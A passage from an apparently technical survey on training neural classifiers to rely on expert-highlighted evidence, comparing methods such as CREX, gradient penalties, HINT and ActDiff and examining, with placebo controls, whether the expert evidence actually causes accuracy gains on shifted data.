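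Suppose the score of a positive review falls from 1.2 to 0.9 when a highlighted phrase is removed, and the margin μ is 0.5. The drop of 0.3 is 60% of the margin, so the penalty is 0.4 times what it would be if the score had not dropped. The drop is also the phrase's contribution as measured by omission. Zaidan and colleagues' method therefore raises contributions inside the highlights, while the confident-explanation loss lowers contributions outside them. Their method tolerates incomplete highlights better because it does not penalize contributions from words the annotator left unmarked.

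With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The test set had only 200 reviews, so the difference is about seven reviews. Zaidan and colleagues checked it with a permutation test, which would also suit CREX. For each test review, they counted how many of nine trained classifiers were right with each method. They then measured how often swapping the two counts for randomly chosen reviews produced a difference in average accuracy as large as the real one. The improvement was significant at every training set size.

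Most of the benefit came from relatively few highlights, as their accuracy figures (in per cent) show.

| Training reviews | No highlights | Half highlighted | All highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| 1,600 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time most annotators needed, so 800 highlighted reviews took about as much work as 1,600 plain ones, and they gave slightly better accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%). Zaidan and colleagues also simulated a lazy annotator by keeping a random fraction of the highlights in every review. The results were almost the same as when they kept all the highlights in that fraction of the reviews. Both findings are for a linear classifier tested on reviews from the same collection, so they are only a rough guide to how many highlights a neural network needs.

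### Texts without highlights

For texts that nobody has highlighted, CREX penalises explanations that are spread over many words. This is the sparsity loss. For a highlighted text, the total objective is

*L*(classification) + λ₁ *L*(confident) + λ₂ *L*(uncertain)

and for a text without highlights it is

*L*(classification) + λ₃ *L*(sparse)

The balance between the classification loss and the explanation losses shifts during training. With the usual logarithmic loss, the classification loss is 0.105 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and 0.010 when the probability is 0.99. A confident-explanation loss of 0.30 with λ₁ = 0.1 adds 0.03, which is less than a third of the first figure and three times the second. The explanation losses can therefore dominate once the network fits its training labels well, even if their weights are small.

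The sparsity loss contains no domain knowledge. It rests on the assumption that a good explanation uses few inputs, but artifacts often involve very few. The X-ray classifier that uses only the metal marker has a nearly minimal explanation, whereas a film review's verdict usually draws on several sentences.

A word list would add some knowledge to these texts with little effort. *ER-Test* (2022) combines two published lexicons of emotionally loaded words into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, leaving out 136 whose sentiment the lexicons disagreed on. Any listed words in a training text serve as its highlights. About 7% of the training texts contained no listed words, so the network trained only on their labels. For hate speech, the list instead contains words that the network should ignore. Like an experts' list of risk factors, a lexicon doesn't account for the individual case,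 so "enchanting" counts as evidence even in a review that calls a film "anything but enchanting".

### Results on film reviews

Du and colleagues trained three kinds of network on film reviews and on beer reviews, running each experiment three times. They used a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of words; an LSTM, which reads the words in order and carries a memory forward; and a network with attention. The clearest result is for the CNN on film reviews, where they also tested accuracy on other reviews from Kaggle, a site that hosts datasets.

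| Film-review CNN | Ordinary training | CREX |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the highlights | 2.86 | 2.24 |
| Accuracy on the original test set (%) | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Accuracy on Kaggle reviews (%) | 74.3 | 78.4 |

The 0.1-point difference on the original test set is negligible. The 4.1-point gain on the Kaggle reviews is substantial and removes about 16% of the errors there, though the gains elsewhere were smaller. With later language models, *ER-Test* also found little change on the original test data and sometimes large gains on shifted data.

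Even with CREX, the network was 15.4 points less accurate on the Kaggle reviews than on its own test set. The gap was 19.4 points with ordinary training, so CREX closed about a fifth of it. The rest could come from artifacts that the network still uses, or from differences in vocabulary, length and style unrelated to artifacts. The improvement also doesn't show what in particular the network has stopped using.

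Highlights added 3.7 points on the original collection for Zaidan and colleagues but almost nothing for Du and colleagues, partly because the CNN had less room to improve. Its accuracy without highlights was already above the linear classifier's accuracy with them. The test reviews also came from the same collection, where an artifact is still a good predictor. A network that stops using the artifact therefore loses some accuracy, which reduces any gain from better evidence.

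This makes λ hard to choose, because if the training barely changes accuracy on the original data, a developer can't use that accuracy to find the setting that works best on new data. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues' rule for EYE would work here too, though choosing the strongest penalty that does not significantly reduce validation accuracy does not guarantee the best setting.

Du and colleagues report that CREX also increases training time about sevenfold, from 2.5 to 18.1 minutes. Explaining an average film review by sentence omission requires the network's output for the full text and for 32 shortened versions. Removing the eight highlighted sentences and repeating the process on the remaining 24 would require another 25 outputs, for a total of 58. The hardware can process many versions at once, which is probably why training time rose less than the number of outputs. The extra quarter of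 an hour is trivial for a small CNN, but a sevenfold increase could be prohibitive for a large language model. Methods that match gradients or attention weights to the highlights avoid most of these repeated passes.

### How much the highlights contributed

Training with the sparsity loss alone gave 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gain on the Kaggle reviews, so about a third of the gain required no expert evidence.

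The comparison doesn't establish that the other 2.7 points came from the annotators' knowledge. Like the sparsity loss, the confident-explanation loss makes a network rely on fewer words, whichever words the annotator marked, and it may do this more effectively. The uncertain-explanation loss trains the network on an extra version of every text. Either effect could improve accuracy on new reviews even if the highlights were arbitrary. Training with placebo evidence, such as the same number of highlighted sentences chosen at random, would have separated these effects from the content of the highlights, but Du and colleagues did not do this.

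The experiment with corrupted highlights gives a partial answer. Wrong highlights at a rate of 10% markedly lowered accuracy on other collections, which suggests that the content of the highlights matters. This is decent evidence that wrong highlights do harm, but weaker evidence that right ones help, because steering a network towards misleading words could hurt it even if ordinary training would have found the good words.

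Wrong highlights did much more damage than missing ones, and the reason is not obvious. From the confident-explanation loss alone, we might expect the opposite, because a wrong highlight only exempts a useless word from the penalty, while a missing one penalises a useful word. The uncertain-explanation loss may be part of the reason, since a wrong highlight removes the wrong words from the shortened text. The result agrees with Zaidan and colleagues' simulated lazy annotator, which also suggests that gaps are tolerable. Annotators who are unsure about a phrase are therefore better off leaving it unmarked.

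### Beer reviews and a known artifact

The beer reviews come from a website where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately and also give an overall score. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, report that the ratings are strongly correlated, at 0.635 on average and 0.791 for the most correlated pair. A network trained to predict the appearance rating can therefore do fairly well by using what the reviewer wrote about the smell.

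Researchers thus knew about this artifact before CREX existed, and Du and colleagues' beer test removes it. The test is clearer than the one on Kaggle reviews because a gain can be traced to a particular artifact. But a developer who knows about an artifact can often fix it with less work than highlighting takes. Lei and colleagues dealt with this one by training on reviews whose ratings were less correlated. A stronger argument for expert evidence is that it might protect against artifacts nobody has noticed, but the beer test can't show this.

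The beer highlights are also scarcer and coarser than the film ones. Du and colleagues take them from the data Lei and colleagues used, where only 994 of about 1.58 million reviews have annotations. Du and colleagues train on 4,000 beer reviews but don't say how many have highlights. If all the highlights came from those 994 reviews, at most a quarter of the training reviews could have had any, and the sparsity loss would have applied to the rest. This might be one reason the gains on beer were smaller.

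The annotations record which aspect each sentence is about, not which words justify the rating. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a reviewer gives a beer's look five stars in a sentence that praises its colour but also mentions limited carbonation. The whole sentence counts as evidence for five stars. Such labels can teach a network which sentences are relevant, but not how to interpret them.

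A small number of beer reviews have more precise highlights. For *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), five students highlighted 200 reviews, half positive and half negative, for each of three aspects (look, aroma and palate). They marked short phrases that were sufficient to support the label, and could correct a label they thought was wrong.

Lei and colleagues' own method trains a network for this task without any highlights. One part of the network selects words, and another predicts the rating from those words alone. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for each selected word and for each switch between selected and unselected words. Selecting the first two words of four makes one switch, while selecting the first and third makes three, so the penalty favors unbroken phrases.

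Of the words the method selected for appearance, 96.3% were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a network with attention and 38.3% for a linear classifier. For palate, the figures were 80.2%, 65.3% and 24.9%. Training on less correlated ratings must have helped, but none of these models had any information about which sentences concerned which aspect. This sparsity is stricter than CREX's, because the part that predicts the rating never receives the unselected words. A comparison with such a method, rather than with an ordinary network, would better show whether collecting highlights is worth the expense.

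### Scoring a network with the attribution it was trained on

CREX guides the omission attribution, training its output to match the expert evidence. Du and colleagues also use omission to measure credibility. The fall in divergence from 2.86 to 2.24 shows that the closer match extends to new reviews and is not limited to the training texts. But because the network was trained on the same attribution, the fall is not independent evidence that it relies on different words.

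When text is repeated, the confident-explanation loss can be zero even though the network relies on sentences that weren't highlighted. Suppose a review names the director in two sentences, neither of them highlighted, and the network gives the positive class a probability of 0.90 if the name appears at least once and 0.50 if it doesn't. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.90, so each contributes zero and the loss is zero. Deleting both would lower the probability by 0.40. If the review named the director only once, the loss would be 0.40, so the training discourages the network from using a single mention but not a repeated one.

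The uncertain-explanation loss may not catch this. With the highlighted sentences removed, the probability is still 0.90, but the omission contributions of the two remaining mentions are still zero, so a penalty on those contributions would miss the problem. A penalty on the probability itself would catch it. Anyone implementing this kind of loss should therefore check the class probabilities for the shortened text as well as its explanation.

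Nothing suggests that Du and colleagues' networks used this loophole, and the better accuracy on Kaggle reviews makes it unlikely that only the explanations changed. Still, the accuracy and the divergence are separate results, since sparsity could improve a network's accuracy while the highlights lower its divergence. To connect them, a developer would need to score the trained network with an unguided attribution method, such as integrated gradients, and to edit suspected artifacts and check whether the predictions change less than before.

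### Fairness and attacks

In the journal version, *Learning credible DNNs via incorporating prior knowledge and model local explanation* (2020), Du, Liu and colleagues extend the evaluation from two datasets to several. They again find that CREX significantly raises accuracy on data from beyond the test set. They also report that it makes networks fairer and more robust to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to change the prediction.

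They measure fairness by equality of opportunity, which requires that people who truly belong in the positive class have the same chance of a correct prediction whatever their demographic group. If a hiring model accepts 90% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women, it misses this standard by ten percentage points. Highlights could narrow such a gap when annotators don't highlight words that reveal a person's group, because the training then penalises the network for using them. But if the annotators highlight those words as evidence, the same training lets the network keep relying on them.

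Training a network to match highlighted words could make it more or less robust to attacks. A network that ignores everything outside the evidence is unaffected by changes there, which removes an easy way to attack it. But it also relies on fewer words, so changes to the evidence itself can affect its prediction more. If training turned contributions of (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) into (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0), neutralising the first word would lower the prediction by 0.60 instead of 0.40. Du and colleagues found that robustness improved overall. Anyone repeating the test should design a new attack against the trained network, since an attack built for the ordinary one may target words that the trained network no longer uses.

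## Other ways to train on expert evidence

Training with CREX is slow because it deletes text to measure what the network uses. Several other methods also add a weighted explanation loss to the classification loss, but they use quicker attributions or compare attributions with the evidence in another way. A second group uses the evidence to change the network's input.

### Penalising what lies outside, or matching everything

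*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses two explanation losses. The first penalises attribution outside the evidence by adding it up. The second requires the attributions to match the evidence fully. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attributions and the expert mask, so it is 0 only when the two are proportional. The table shows both losses for a four-word text in which an expert highlighted the first two words.

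| Attributions | Outside the evidence | 1 − cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.29 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The two losses rank the first two networks in opposite orders. Full matching penalises a network for relying on only one of the two highlighted words, even though the other may be redundant, so it suits evidence that the model needs in full. If annotators marked more than necessary, it is safer to penalise only reliance on words outside the highlights.

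### Penalising the input gradient

The best-known method of this kind comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Let *A*ᵢ be 1 if an expert has marked feature *i* as irrelevant to a case and 0 otherwise, and let *p*ₖ be the predicted probability of class *k*. The penalty for that case is

λ Σᵢ ( *A*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₖ )²

Ross and colleagues penalise gradients only for irrelevant features, because the gradient for a relevant feature should often be small when the prediction is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

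The logarithms matter because a network could reduce a penalty on the gradient of the probability itself by becoming more confident. Suppose a two-class network gives pneumonia a probability *p*, and the log-odds rise by *w* for each unit of some feature. The gradient of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*, which is 0.25*w* at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01*w* at *p* = 0.99. The gradient of the summed logarithms is (1 − 2*p*)*w*, which is −0.98*w* at *p* = 0.99. But it is zero at *p* = 0.5, so a penalty on it would miss the network's use of the feature there. *GradMask* (2019) uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores before they become probabilities, which in this example has size *w* whatever the value of *p*. This method works only with two classes. The paper's experiments showed less overfitting on small medical datasets, although shrinking the images may have left some tumours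 too small to detect.

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network reached only 55% accuracy in testing, compared with 96% for the same design on digits without squares. Penalising gradients on the squares restored accuracy to the 96% baseline.

They also found that a few annotations can be enough. On small artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules, annotating about 1,000 images (5% of the data) made the network switch rules. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough.

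### Contributions instead of slopes

A gradient penalty has no effect on a feature whose influence has levelled off. For example, it would miss two artifact words in a film review if either word alone were enough to decide the prediction.

Integrated gradients would detect them, but it takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per case and needs a baseline input. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, solve both problems with expected gradients. The attribution of feature *i* is the average of

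(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ

over baselines *x*′ drawn from the training data and values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. One random draw per case at each training step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

Erion and colleagues use this attribution with knowledge of how features are related, rather than which features matter. To predict how leukaemia samples respond to drugs, they penalised differences in attribution between genes that interact in a published gene network. This significantly improved predictions. Training with a randomised gene network, a form of placebo evidence, did no better than ordinary training, so the improvement depended on the network's biological content. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients gave no significant improvement either.

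*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual decomposition, which splits the signal at each layer into one part from a chosen group of features and another from everything else. At the output, the first part is the group's contribution, β. The loss is the absolute difference between β and a target value, and the target is zero if the group is an artifact.

Working with groups makes it possible to penalise artifacts that have no fixed location. In one experiment, each digit had its own colour in the training data, and the colours were inverted in the test data. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, because a single pixel carries colour but not shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while penalties on gradients and expected gradients did no better than the 10% expected from guessing. The network still misclassified more than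 two thirds of the digits, so it still relied heavily on colour.

Their medical test used photographs of skin lesions, in which about half of the benign images but none of the cancerous ones include a coloured patch. Software found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to outline them. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 with ordinary training and 0.89 with the penalty. Leaving the images with patches out of training gave 0.88, so the penalty did little better than this simpler remedy. Ross and colleagues' penalty scored only 0.75, but Rieger and colleagues had to run it with small batches and little tuning because of memory limits.

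Both the ordinary and the penalised network had also learned to use rulers, which appeared in roughly 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. Penalising the use of one artifact doesn't stop a network from using others. Penalising the use of anything outside the lesion would also cover rulers, but it requires an outline of every lesion.

### Attention and rankings

Training attention weights to match the evidence seems to require the least extra computation, since the network computes them anyway. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried this on questions about pictures, where networks often ignore the picture and answer "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The training didn't reduce this problem, because the layers after the attention layer can still fail to use the region that received the attention. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in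 *VisFIS*, also abandoned attention supervision after early experiments.

HINT, from Selvaraju and colleagues, instead trains a network so that its gradient-based importance scores rank the regions of a picture in the same order as people do. The human rankings come from people who saw a blurred picture and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question about it. HINT compares only the order because human scores and gradients have different scales. For every pair of regions that the network ranks in the wrong order, the loss adds the difference between their two importance scores. Suppose people rank the bananas above the market stall and the stall above the sky, and the network's scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the bananas and the stall are in the wrong order, so the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the bananas score slightly higher than the stall, even if much of the attribution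 is still on the stall.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the most common answers differ between training and testing. With human maps for about 6% of the training data, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points to 46.7%, though later tests with random maps cast doubt on whether the human evidence caused such gains. HINT's λ, which Selvaraju and colleagues set to 10, multiplies the classification loss, so a larger value gives the explanation *less* weight. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) also aligns gradients with human evidence.

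### Setting λ and the cost of training

Validation accuracy is a poor guide to choosing λ, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two losses are about the same size. In their test, they compared the losses at the start of training. Changing λ by a factor of ten in either direction made little difference, but with a much larger λ the network did no better than guessing. Dembinsky and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 and found that small values already changed the explanations and larger ones had little further effect.

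Some published results depend on a choice of λ that a developer could not make in practice. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tuned their methods on validation films in which the artifact's link with the disease was reversed, as in the test films. A developer would need to know the artifact to build such a validation set.

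Gradient penalties slow training because they require differentiating a derivative. On the digits with grey squares, Rieger and colleagues measured 4.7 seconds per pass through the data for ordinary training, 11.2 for the gradient penalty, 17.1 for contextual decomposition and 17.8 for expected gradients. All three methods increase training time by a smaller factor than CREX, which increases it sevenfold.

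The two teams disagree about which method is more efficient on larger networks. Rieger and colleagues call contextual decomposition much more efficient than gradient methods and say expected gradients was too slow to run on the skin images. Erion and colleagues repeated the comparison while training the whole network and found that expected gradients was faster and used less memory. They attribute the earlier result to frozen early layers, which let Rieger and colleagues calculate part of the decomposition in advance. Contextual decomposition therefore suits retraining only the last layers of an existing network. But it needs separate rules for each type of layer, whereas expected gradients works with any network that has gradients.

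### Changing what the network receives

Zaidan and colleagues made contrast examples by deleting highlighted phrases, an early way to put expert evidence into the training data. For images, the simplest way is to train only on the evidence and test on full images. Viviano and colleagues shuffle the pixels outside the expert's mask, which destroys shapes there without adding a uniform black border that the network could learn to use.

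This can fail badly if only one class has masks. In the pneumonia data, annotators drew boxes only on films that showed pneumonia, so the pattern of shuffling may have revealed the label. That could explain why, even without a planted artifact in the data, a network trained on the masked films had an AUC of 0.50 on full films, no better than guessing, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training.

Viviano and colleagues' own method, ActDiff, gives the network both versions of each image. If *h*(*x*) stands for the signals in a late layer, the added loss is

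λ ‖*h*(*x* masked) − *h*(*x*)‖

which is zero when the surroundings make no difference to those signals. They tested it on films where the direction of the X-ray beam was linked to pneumonia in training and the link was reversed in testing. AUC was 0.20 with ordinary training and 0.68 with ActDiff. With no such link in the data, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, a high price for protection against an artifact that may not exist.

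VisFIS combines both families of methods. Let *e* be the expert mask, *x*ₑ the input with everything outside the evidence replaced by a fixed filler, and *x*ᵤ the input with the evidence replaced. Ying and colleagues add four objectives to the classification loss, each with its own weight:

- **Sufficiency:** the classification loss on *x*ₑ, which is low if the network gives the right answer from the evidence alone.
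- **Uncertainty:** the KL divergence between equal probabilities for all answers and the network's output on *x*ᵤ, which is zero if the network has no preference once the evidence is gone.
- **Invariance:** the sum of the absolute attributions outside the evidence, after scaling the attributions to a standard length.
- **Alignment:** 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attributions and *e*. (The paper prints the similarity without the minus sign, and minimising that would push the two apart.)

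The uncertainty objective penalises any confident prediction on *x*ᵤ, so it closes CREX's loophole for artifacts that a text mentions more than once. However, equal probabilities are the wrong target when one class is rare. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a network that receives no information about the lungs should give a probability of 10%, so the target should be the class frequencies. The shape of the gap can also reveal the removed object, so Dembinsky and colleagues cover the object with a circle.

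VisFIS improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on shifted test data from CLEVR-XAI, a visual question-answering benchmark. Its attribution losses worked better with plain gradients than with expected gradients. Erion and colleagues found the opposite on other tasks, so both are worth trying. Dembinsky and colleagues found that sufficiency improved accuracy on shifted data more than the attribution losses did.

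### What the theory says

Expert evidence can reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs, because it rules out some models in advance. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) cites a standard result for linear models that a measure of how easily the model can fit noise is at most *B*/√*m*. Here *m* is the number of examples, and *B* grows with the permitted size of the weights and inputs. Suppose there are 100 features of similar size and an expert correctly rules out 75. The length of the input vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) halves, and so does *B*. A quarter of the examples then gives the same bound.

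The paper also analyses how many cases experts must annotate for a model that satisfies their constraints on those cases to satisfy them on new ones. The annotated cases need expert evidence but no labels. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every input, so a model that satisfies a gradient constraint on one case satisfies it on all. A neural network's gradient varies from case to case, so satisfying the constraint on one annotated case guarantees little about other cases.

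Ross and colleagues trained a network on artificial images that could be classified by either of two rules. When they penalised it for using any pixels except those needed for one rule, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. But when they penalised it for using the pixels for that rule, leaving it to learn the other, accuracy on small training sets was lower than with no penalty, probably because the second rule was harder to learn. Evidence that rules out an easy artifact can likewise increase the amount of data a model needs.

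A gradient penalty doesn't guarantee that an artifact stops influencing predictions. A gradient is the slope at one point, and a network's output can be flat at every training example but steep in between. Suppose a feature is 1 when an X-ray has a metal marker and 0 when it doesn't, and the predicted probability of pneumonia stays near 0 until the feature reaches 0.4 and near 1 once it passes 0.6. The gradient with respect to this feature is zero on every X-ray, so the penalty is zero, yet adding the marker reverses the prediction.

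The penalty guarantees a small effect only if the slope cannot change quickly. If the slope is zero at a training example and changes at a rate of at most *L*, moving the feature by a distance *d* changes the output by at most ½*Ld*². With *d* = 1, keeping the marker's effect to at most 0.1 by this bound requires an *L* of at most 0.2. Making a whole network that smooth also limits how sharply it can respond to signs of disease. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing explanation-based methods need such strong smoothing and perform worse because of it.

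Heo and colleagues instead vary the features that the expert marked as irrelevant and train the network to be robust to those changes. For the X-ray classifier, this could mean adding the marker to some films and erasing it from others without changing the labels. Ross and colleagues had avoided such methods because someone has to decide what counts as a realistic change for each kind of data. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining robustness training with an earlier explanation-based method.

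### Doing without annotators

Outlines and highlights take a lot of work to produce, but domain knowledge can also come from sources that don't require anyone to annotate individual cases, such as the colour rule for skin patches and the published gene network. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Talies and colleagues in which a network locates the tips of cracks in materials. The target for its explanations comes from the physical stress field around the crack tip.

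Other methods use no domain knowledge. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) hides the features with the smallest gradients and trains the network to give nearly the same output without them. ALIGN, from Hong, Chen and colleagues' *From Attribution to Action* (2025), alternates between training two networks, a masker and a classifier. The masker learns to select a small, smooth region of the image. Its main loss is low when the classifier is confident of the correct label given only that region, but not given only the rest of the image. The classifier then learns to predict the label and to match its heatmap to the masker's region.

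Hong, Chen and colleagues trained ALIGN on one of four photograph collections at a time and tested it on the other three. It was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations, but less accurate than ordinary training in the other four. It averaged 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. They also replaced the masker with SAM, a general-purpose model that outlines objects. They write that this improved on training without masks, but in their results table it lowered accuracy on all four collections when the training and test photographs came from the same collection.

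ALIGN can't replace expert evidence, because its losses don't distinguish an artifact from a legitimate reason. For a classifier that detects pneumonia by the metal marker, the marker is an ideal region because it is small and smooth, and the classifier's confidence depends on it. ALIGN begins with a period of ordinary training, so the classifier could already rely on the marker when the masker starts to learn. Matching the heatmap to the masker's region would then reinforce that reliance.

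Ross and colleagues propose consulting the expert after training. They train a network, mark the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train another network that is penalised for relying on those features, and repeat. This produces a series of networks that rely on different features, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network matched the baseline accuracy without any annotation. The expert judges a handful of networks instead of annotating thousands of images, but must still recognise an artifact from an explanation, which most participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study failed to do.

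## Whether the expert evidence causes the improvement

Several of these methods raise accuracy on shifted test sets, and their developers usually credit the expert evidence, but adding an explanation loss also changes training in other ways. It competes with the classification loss, so the network fits its training labels less closely, and some methods also train on masked copies of every case. Either change could make the network rely less on an artifact, regardless of what the expert marked.

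When the answers in the test set are distributed differently from those in the training set, accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the expert evidence. Suppose 80% of the yes-or-no questions in a training set have the answer "no", while 80% of those in the test set have the answer "yes". A network that ignores the pictures and always answers "no" gets 20% of the test questions right. If some change in training makes it guess at random instead, it gets about 50% right, a gain of 30 points, even though it still ignores the pictures.

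A developer can check for this with three controls:

- **Placebo evidence:** train in the same way, but with random or deliberately wrong evidence. If accuracy rises just as much, the content of the expert evidence did not cause the gain.
- **A plain regulariser:** restrain the training with a penalty that uses no evidence at all. This measures how much of the gain is available without an expert.
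- **A test without a shift:** test on data like the training data. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the network has lost a useful cue without finding a better one.

### Random evidence that works as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) applied all three controls to visual question answering (VQA). They took a network already trained on labels and trained it further with HINT on the examples that had human evidence. For one placebo, they inverted the human scores, so that the least important region of each picture became the most important. For another, they gave every region a random score, drawn either once or again on each pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five runs.

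| Training | Shifted test (VQA-CP) | Training data (VQA-CP) | Test without a shift (VQAv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human evidence | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted evidence | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random evidence | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
| HINT, redrawn random evidence | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Regulariser, no evidence | 48.9 | 78.0 | 62.6 |

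Self-critical reasoning, Wu and Mooney's method, gave the same pattern, with 49.1% for human evidence and 49.1% to 49.2% for the placebos.

The regulariser is almost absurdly simple. It trains the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one. If *p* is the score of the correct answer, the combined loss for that answer is

−log *p* − λ log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the ideal score is 0.5, whereas the classification loss alone would push it towards 1. Shrestha and colleagues got their best result by applying this to a fixed 1% of the training questions.

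Nearly all of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, for which "no" is more common in the training data and "yes" in the test data, much as in the invented example above. Accuracy on these questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human evidence and to 66.9% with fixed random evidence. On questions with numerical answers, where finding the right objects should matter most, it rose from 12.0% to 13.8% with either kind of evidence.

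The content of the evidence did have some effect. Without a shift, HINT lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with human evidence and by 4.9 with fixed random evidence. Self-critical reasoning had the same overall accuracy with both kinds of evidence, but the results differed by question type. On questions that were neither yes-or-no nor numerical, accuracy was 48.0% with human evidence and 45.1% with fixed random evidence, while on yes-or-no questions human evidence did worse. Training on labels alone gave 47.2% on the same open questions, so the human evidence mostly prevented a loss there and explains little of the nine-point overall gain.

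Shrestha and colleagues also counted correct answers that were wrongly grounded, meaning that the region with the largest gradient was not among the three regions that the human evidence ranks highest. After training with human evidence, 70.2% of HINT's correct answers and 80.2% of self-critical reasoning's were wrongly grounded, and the percentages were even higher with the placebos. The measure may be too strict, because detected regions often overlap and a region ranked fourth can contain the same object as the top one. But it should favour HINT, because it uses gradients, the same attribution that HINT guides during training.

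Agreement with people can also rise without any human input. The rank correlation between gradients and human scores was 0.01 with labels only. It rose to 0.10 after HINT with human evidence, but it also rose to 0.05 with fixed random evidence. A developer who reported only the rise in agreement could mistake a side effect of training for learning from the expert.

Part of the problem is that a network can answer questions in a shifted test correctly without relying properly on the relevant image regions. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that an ordinary network answered 44.6% of questions correctly on a shifted version of GQA, another question-answering dataset, but about two thirds of those correct answers did not depend properly on the relevant regions. They then built a test that is hard to pass without using those regions. They kept each question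 but changed the object in the network's description of the picture, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changed too. The network's accuracy on this test was 16.3%. It rose to 64.4% after training on descriptions that always gave the relevant objects accurately, with no change to how often each answer occurred. This training did not use an explanation loss, but the result shows how much correct information about the evidence can improve accuracy when the test requires the network to use that evidence.

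### Better accuracy without better agreement

If expert evidence improves accuracy by directing a network to the right region, accuracy and agreement with the experts should rise together. Viviano and colleagues tested this on the films that linked pneumonia to the direction of the X-ray beam. Of the films with pneumonia, 90% were taken from one direction in training and 90% from the other in testing. They used IoU to measure agreement with the experts' boxes and averaged the results over ten runs. Occlusion, one of their attribution methods, blanks out each part of the film in turn and records how much the output changes.

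| Training | AUC, link reversed | IoU, input gradient | IoU, occlusion | AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Masked films only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

ActDiff greatly improved AUC, although its overlap with the experts' boxes fell slightly. GradMask improved the overlap but left AUC at chance. That gain in overlap is less impressive than it looks, because GradMask guides a form of input gradient, and the overlap did not improve when measured with occlusion.

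The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means that it ranked most pairs of patients backwards. The AUC of 0.49 with GradMask is still far better, so GradMask evidently reduced the reliance on beam direction. Either the network failed to learn the signs of pneumonia, or it learned some of them and its remaining reliance on beam direction cancelled out the benefit.

The kind of artifact probably matters. Beam direction affects the whole film, including the area inside the boxes, so no box can separate it from the disease. Viviano and colleagues add that a network can learn to detect a pattern inside the box and then respond to the same pattern elsewhere. On artificial images, where the artifact was a small square in a corner, agreement and AUC did rise together.

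In a second X-ray test, on enlarged hearts, the disease was linked to the hospital. AUC was 0.70 with ordinary training, 0.73 with ActDiff and 0.74 with GradMask, and both methods improved the overlap considerably. Training on masked films gave the best AUC, 0.77, but did not improve the overlap. The differences in AUC are small compared with the variation between runs.

Without a shift, ActDiff harmed the detection of enlarged hearts even more than the detection of pneumonia. For enlarged hearts, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.63, though the runs varied widely. None of these comparisons used placebo boxes, so we can't determine from them how much of ActDiff's gain under the shift depended on where the experts drew their boxes.

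### Mixed results on text

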